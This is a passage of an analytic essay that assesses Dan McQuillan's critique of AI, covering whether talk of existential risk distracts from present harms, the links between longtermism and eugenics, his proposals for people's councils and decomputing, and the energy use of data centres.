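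In March 2026 McQuillan was still describing AI as "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims", in the words of Western University's notice for his talk. According to the notice, such a technology continues to attract huge investment because AI is a symptom of a political order in breakdown, "a fake solution to real crises". This argument depends on AI failing. If AI does much of what its makers promise, the expectation of profit is enough to explain the investment. He could claim only that AI won't repair a health service. That may well be true, but expected profit would still explain the investment, since a company can make money selling software to a hospital that stays just as short of nurses.

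McQuillan's argument about work, by contrast, is stronger if AI works well. In the ChatGPT post he says that governments and institutions want technology "good enough to replace human workers", or at least to make their jobs insecure. An employer who replaces staff with a bad system may have to hire them back. If the system is good, the employer no longer needs them, and they lose their main source of bargaining power. His worry about public services that depend on a handful of companies also grows if AI works, because a useful system is harder to give up. His objection to sorting claimants applies even if the sorting is accurate.

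So most of his politics would still hold if AI worked, and his low opinion of AI may even make his political goals harder to achieve. For example, a union that believes AI can't do its members' jobs has little reason to bargain over it early.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts

McQuillan writes in his June 2023 essay that a focus on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects) "sucks attention from everyday harms". Many critics of AI made similar arguments that year, and two political scientists have since tested one version.

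Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how likely various outcomes were, how serious they would be, or how capable AI was of causing them.

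The doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. The one result in McQuillan's favour came from the second experiment, where people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment, designed partly to repeat the test, found no such drop.

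This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or job losses, at least straight afterwards. But participants could rate every risk highly, whereas newspaper space, ministers' time and foundations' budgets are limited. McQuillan was writing about public debate, where those limits apply. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments didn't test effects on funding, expertise or regulatory attention.

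Swoboda and colleagues find little sign of distraction in policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the examples are easy to check. However, they come from 2023 and 2024, and two governments are a small sample.

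*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety and placed a fellow in the office of Martin Heinrich, one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows influence, but to show that AI safety distracts from present harms, they would also need evidence that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to those harms. A donor worried about extinction might have given to pandemic prevention instead.

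Whether the attention is misplaced also depends on the size of the risk, a question McQuillan hoped to set aside. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for dismissing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI does harm today. Concerns about present and future harm can support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems could make other existential risks worse. McQuillan could use that argument, since a state that has lost its citizens' trust will handle a pandemic or a war badly.

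### IQ, eugenics and the far future

McQuillan calls the concept of AGI "inseparable" from a hierarchy of intelligence that has supported ideas of innate supremacy since the age of empire. This claim has a historical basis. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to measure inherited ability. Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet IQ test, was a eugenicist, and American states sterilised people whom officials had classed as "feeble-minded". The phrase "human-level AI" still implies that intelligence lies on one scale, and people who believe this may easily come to think that those higher up matter more.

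He extends the charge to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. He links to *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a 2021 Current Affairs essay in which the philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that the "potential" longtermists want to protect includes replacing humanity with a superior "posthuman" species. The historical link to eugenics is again partly real, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

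Torres's stronger objection is to the arithmetic. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider a future containing 10¹⁴ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then has an expected value of

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives,

the same as saving a million people today. Torres also quotes Nick Beckstead, who wrote in his 2013 dissertation that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more. McQuillan says that for longtermists the vulnerability of millions of people "counts as nothing". Strictly, each present life counts as much as a future one, but the future lives are so numerous that the present ones rarely affect the answer.

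Longtermists have replied that they know this history and should worry about it, but that their motives come largely from Peter Singer's arguments for helping the global poor. They also point out that extinction would kill people of every race, most of whom aren't white. Some concede that donors have moved money from global poverty to long-term causes, which hurts poor people alive now. These replies address the accusation about motives better than they address Beckstead's ranking, which follows from the method whatever the motives of the person using it.

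The origin of an idea is a reason to look harder at numbers that depend on judgement, particularly when the people supplying them share an outlook, though it doesn't settle whether an AI could cause a catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and take long-term risks seriously, but they object that probabilities of AI disaster come from polling experts about something unprecedented and are then treated in the calculation as measured frequencies. Nobody would be able to tell if the 10⁻⁸ above were a thousand times too high, an error that would reduce the million lives to a thousand.

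But one can worry about extinction without that arithmetic. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting any future people. A system could also be dangerous even if intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale, because it could be very good at planning or at breaking into computers and poor at much else. The uneven record of current models fits McQuillan's view that intelligence isn't one quantity, but not his view that the models have no intelligence.

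His claim that longtermism suits the far right is the least well supported. Elon Musk, who led DOGE, admires Bostrom and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. But the instructions for marking veterans' contracts had nothing to do with the far future, and Heinrich, the senator in AlgorithmWatch's example of influence, is a Democrat. Müller and Spielkamp also cite the investor Peter Thiel, who spoke at an effective altruism summit in 2013 and now warns against the kind of world government that might restrain technology. The far right could pursue the politics McQuillan fears without longtermism, and may dislike its calls for regulation.

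Some longtermists share a version of his fear. The philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. If AI helped an authoritarian government make itself permanent, that would meet Ord's definition even if the AI were not superintelligent.

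## People's councils and decomputing

McQuillan expects regulation to do little to prevent AI from making authoritarian government easier. Since 2018 he has instead proposed people's councils, which are self-organised assemblies of workers or affected people that question, limit or refuse AI in their own setting.

### Why he doesn't rely on ethics codes or the state

In his 2019 essay, McQuillan calls AI ethics "a PR exercise" that calms the public while industry carries on. He takes law more seriously, but he thinks laws against unfair algorithms treat society as if it were already fair, and so do nothing about injustices that are legal.

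He also made a mathematical argument in 2018 about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, 42% of black defendants and 22% of white ones had received a medium or high score. The company that makes COMPAS replied that its scores meant the same for everyone, since about 60% of defendants who scored seven reoffended, whatever their race. Both claims could be right, as an invented example shows.

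| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Others flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 13% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is three times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. To cut the share of harmless people flagged in group A from 40% to 13% without changing how likely flagged people are to reoffend, the model would have to flag only 100 of the group's reoffenders instead of 300. McQuillan concludes that people have to settle such trade-offs by discussing their values. He is right, though a parliament could also hold that discussion.

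McQuillan distrusts parliaments mainly because he thinks governments have staked too much on AI to restrain it. He made this criticism of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the British Labour government's January 2025 programme for more computing power and "AI Growth Zones". He thinks Labour uses AI to promise change without confronting powerful interests. Soon after the 2024 election, Google published its conditions for AI growth in Britain, including more data centres and looser copyright rules. The government then classed data centres as critical national infrastructure and suggested weakening copyright protection. Google may have influenced these decisions, though a government this keen on growth might have done the same anyway.

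He calls the plan "a gift to the far right" because he expects AI to make public services worse while sorting people into groups that can be blamed. Some of the regions the plan is meant to revive had already seen anti-immigrant riots. His prediction depends on AI failing in hospitals and schools, and he was too quick to assume that it would. In the same article, he describes the plan's claims about AI agents as "dated and discredited", but agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

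By July 2025 McQuillan was arguing in *Decomputing as Resistance* (2025) that regulatory frameworks "have little traction in the current moment". Recent European law partly supports him. The amendment that banned apps for making fake nude images of people also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, a category that covers much of the welfare software governments use, until December 2027 at the earliest. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, so regulation can still address one of the harms he complains about, although hardly anyone would defend such apps.

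McQuillan also rejects "sovereign AI", which a country would control itself so that the US government couldn't switch it off. He says it keeps the same centralised structures, and he notes that the far-right bloc in the EU supports technological sovereignty. A reader replied under the essay that a far-right member had been in charge of a parliamentary report, but the other parties had voted out everything that member put in, and that digital sovereignty now has cross-party support. McQuillan's better point is that a wrongly accused claimant is no better off if the model behind the accusation is British rather than American. But public ownership would address his complaint that AI hands public services to a few American companies.

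### How a people's council would work

McQuillan suggests that councils could form from union branches, parent-teacher associations or activist groups. Everyone has an equal say, and the council decides by consensus. He distinguishes these councils from citizens' juries, where the organisers pick the participants and the question, and officials may make the important decisions elsewhere.

The People's Panel on AI, which met in London around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, was closer to a jury. The campaign group Connected by Data brought together eleven members of the public, who attended events, questioned experts and wrote recommendations. They could advise ministers and companies but had no power to stop anything.

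In his June 2025 seminar at Goldsmiths, McQuillan applied the idea to a university, with a council of staff and students. In an invented example, a university wants to license a chatbot to comment on essay drafts. The council would first ask why the university needs it. If the reason is that each tutor has too many students, the council might decide that the university should hire more tutors.

The council would then do what Illich called "counterfoil research", which involves spotting the early signs of a "murderous logic" in a tool and designing tools that leave people freer. For the practical questions, McQuillan turns to the *Matrix of Convivial Technologies* by Andrea Vetter, a degrowth researcher. One question is how a technology affects relations between people. The council could investigate this within a term by checking whether tutors spend the hours they save with students or the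 university gives them more students.

Another of Vetter's questions is how the technology interacts with living organisms and ecologies. This is harder for a single council to use. In 2025 Google and OpenAI both put a typical text query at roughly 0.3 watt-hours. If 20,000 students each ask 500 questions a year, that comes to

20,000 × 500 × 0.3 Wh = 3,000 kWh,

which is about what one British household uses. Long tasks and the training of the model would add more, but a council that looked only at its own university would find little to object to. The environmental case against AI depends on adding up everyone's use, and one council controls almost none of it.

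The university's managers could also ignore the council. McQuillan accepts that his programme needs the "counter-power" of organised resistance. Lecturers could refuse to use the chatbot, their union could bargain over it, and students could walk out. McQuillan gives the example of 17-year-olds who in 2018 resisted an online learning platform that Facebook's philanthropic arm had backed. They told Mark Zuckerberg that they were "learning very little to nothing" and walked out of school. (He places the school in California, where the platform came from, but the students were in Brooklyn.)

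A council at a British university would have a different problem. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 92% of students were using AI, so most of the student members would be users. If the council had to decide by consensus, any disagreement would leave the default in place. One opponent could block the chatbot if the university needed the council's approval to buy it, but one supporter could get it through if the university was free to buy it unless the council objected. McQuillan would have to say which rule applies, and the managers would probably want to be free to buy unless the council objects.

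Someone could also accept everything McQuillan says about chatbots and learning and still want universities to teach careful use, because graduates will encounter these systems at work. McQuillan would call this "AI realism", but the label is unfair to a lecturer who thinks society could refuse AI and only doubts that it will do so before this year's students graduate.

### His precedents

McQuillan draws mostly on workers who claimed a say in what technology was for. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, wanted to put down "all machinery hurtful to the Commonality", according to an 1812 letter that McQuillan quotes. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that made parts for weapons, drew up a plan for socially useful products such as wind turbines and hybrid power packs for vehicles. *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* adds the GKN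 axle factory in Florence. When the owners wanted to close the factory, its workers occupied it and raised money from the public to switch to making cargo bikes and solar panels.

These examples also show how hard it is to win. The British army put down the Luddites, and managers at Lucas rejected the plan, although many of its ideas later became ordinary products. The GKN workers could occupy their factory, but people on benefits have no workplace to occupy and cannot strike against the welfare office.

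Patients' councils in psychiatric hospitals, which McQuillan cited in his 2018 proposal, are a better precedent for people's councils. He knew the setting from volunteering as an advocate who told people in psychiatric detention about their rights. Through these councils, patients got hospitals to consider their accounts alongside those of the professionals, without abolishing psychiatry.

### From rebuilding AI to refusing it

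McQuillan at first wanted something similar for machine learning. In 2018 he wrote that its methods were not inherently bad or dangerous, and that councils could help reclaim them. A year later he wanted councils to "transform machine learning into a form of critical pedagogy", roughly, using it to learn together why a problem exists. In his essay on bureaucracy, he called for an "alter-AI". The publisher's description of his 2022 book still presents councils as "a way to restructure AI through mutual aid". By 2025, he wanted them to "collectivize the refusal of AI".

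The growth of the models may explain part of this change. A council could reasonably ask a city to drop an input from a welfare model and train it again. It couldn't do this with a large language model. McQuillan gives the size of ChatGPT as 175 billion adjustable values and the computation behind such models as around 10²⁶ calculations. The first figure is for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual rule of six calculations per value per token, its training took

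6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ calculations,

about 300 times fewer than 10²⁶. The higher figure fits later models. Either is far beyond a parent-teacher association.

But if a council exists to refuse AI, the outcome is decided before anyone meets. Suppose a council of claimants votes to keep a chatbot that helps them fill in forms and appeal against decisions. The council would satisfy McQuillan's democratic standard but fail his political one. His earlier proposal handled this case better, because its councils could change a system as well as reject it.

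Early reviewers had doubts about the remedy. Toni Selkälä (2022), in *Healthily futile*, called the book "less of a theory and more of a Manifesto", and objected that a critique shouldn't rest on a caricature of AI. Andrus and tang, in their otherwise admiring review for the technology newsletter Reboot, found the paths forward vaguer than they had hoped. McQuillan asks people to put their hopes in councils instead of regulators, so he should give some account of how a council would enforce a decision, even in a manifesto.

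Schneider is more worried about results. He calls the recent record of such assemblies "tragically meager" and says that no notable ones formed to resist AI after ChatGPT appeared. He considers the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America the nearest thing to a major victory, and credits it to "old-fashioned institutional unionism". The contract that ended the strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, but lets writers use it if the studio agrees. This example partly supports McQuillan's case, since he counts union branches among the bodies that could become councils. But the writers won control over the terms of use, which is closer to what McQuillan wanted in 2018 than to what he wants now.

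### What decomputing means

Decomputing is the wider programme that the councils would serve. In June 2024 HOLO quoted McQuillan describing it as "a logic for resisting datacentres". In his article on Labour's plan, he extended the idea to include care in place of technical fixes, and new infrastructure such as renewable energy co-operatives. By April 2026 he was describing decomputing as a combination of degrowth, deautomatisation and conviviality.

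Degrowth means organising an economy around social and environmental needs instead of rising output. McQuillan says it "doesn't mean stunting economic activity", but decomputing would limit the building of data centres. In his March 2026 talk for Western University, he broadened the dispute over data centres into a question about who should control all of society's energy and water. A reader could oppose a local data centre without raising that broader question.

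Deautomatisation means taking decisions back from systems that run without anyone thinking about them. The idea comes from McQuillan's reading of Arendt, who used "automatism" for processes that continue outside deliberate control. In a welfare office, it would mean having caseworkers who can listen and use their judgement. This would help only if the rules allowed them to do so. Dutch officials ruined many families by applying a harsh rule by hand.

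Conviviality is Illich's standard that tools should widen people's freedom to act for themselves and with one another. It can conflict with the other two parts. For example, a speech program on a disabled person's laptop is automated, but it may give its user much more freedom. McQuillan praises the disability movement for understanding how tools can support autonomy, so he would presumably want to keep the program.

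The April preprint also proposes a turn towards "infrastructuring the common good". In September, McQuillan reused the phrase in the title of his second 2026 preprint, "Beyond AI: Infrastructuring the Common Good".

### Whether scale is the problem

McQuillan bases decomputing on the premise that AI "demands scale and depends on it". The energy figures largely support him. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 it projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, growth of nearly 16% a year. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or roughly 390 terawatt-hours. McQuillan mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has pitched five-gigawatt data centres. One of these running at full power all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours,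 9% of the 2025 total.

He predicts that future power cuts will bring "a contest between data centers and the rest of us". This is exaggerated for the world as a whole, since 1,000 terawatt-hours would be only about 3% of electricity use in 2030. But electricity shortages are local. In west London, a cluster of data centres took up so much grid capacity that it delayed new housing. The agency also reports that planned projects in places such as Texas and Denmark far exceed what the grids there can now support. Some of those projects will never go ahead, so the 1,000 terawatt-hour figure already allows for some of the limits that McQuillan wants protesters to impose.

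His premise is weaker as an account of the harm. Robodebt needed only simple arithmetic, and Rotterdam's decision trees needed very little computing power, so both systems could have run even if protesters had stopped every large data centre. Refusing data centres might limit language models, and it would certainly save electricity and water, but it wouldn't protect welfare claimants from the kind of sorting McQuillan's argument began with. For that, campaigners would need to demand deautomatisation from the welfare office.

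### When councils disagree, or refuse something useful

Councils will sometimes want different things. Radiographers might refuse a scan-reading system because it threatens their jobs, while patients waiting for results want it. If one town refuses a data centre, the developer can try the next town, which may need the money.

In 2018 McQuillan proposed that local councils working on the same issue should form regional councils, made up of deputies whom the local councils could recall. He took this from the American social theorist Murray Bookchin, but he prefers consensus to the majority voting Bookchin defended. Consensus makes deadlock more likely, because a single deputy can block a decision and those who compromise can be recalled. If the regional council could overrule the local ones, it would start to resemble the kind of authority he wants to avoid.

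He has a possible answer in the work of Stafford Beer, the British management theorist who designed Project Cybersyn for Salvador Allende's government in Chile. Schneider notes that McQuillan's book cites the project on its last page. Factories sent figures to Santiago by telex, and a computer checked them for unusual changes. Each factory had some time to solve its own problem before the alert went to a higher level. Councils could borrow this rule, so that a regional body would step in only when local ones had failed to agree. But Cybersyn had a government's backing, and it ended with the coup of 1973. It was also a computer system for running much of a national economy, so McQuillan's citing it shows that he doesn't object to all large-scale computing.

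The harm from refusing useful AI is a harder problem. In 2019 McQuillan suggested that new Luddites might look like the residents of Chandler, Arizona, who blockaded Waymo's self-driving vans and threw rocks at them. One mother, whose child a van had nearly hit, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test. She had a good case at the time, but in November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo was assessing its own product, but even half that reduction would prevent many injuries.

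If a council had kept the cars out, some people would have been hurt in crashes that the cars would have avoided. Nobody can tell in advance who those people are, so they can't turn up to the council as an affected group, whereas a driver who expects to lose his job can. The council could still have demanded a trial on emptier roads, with published crash data and a date for a second vote.
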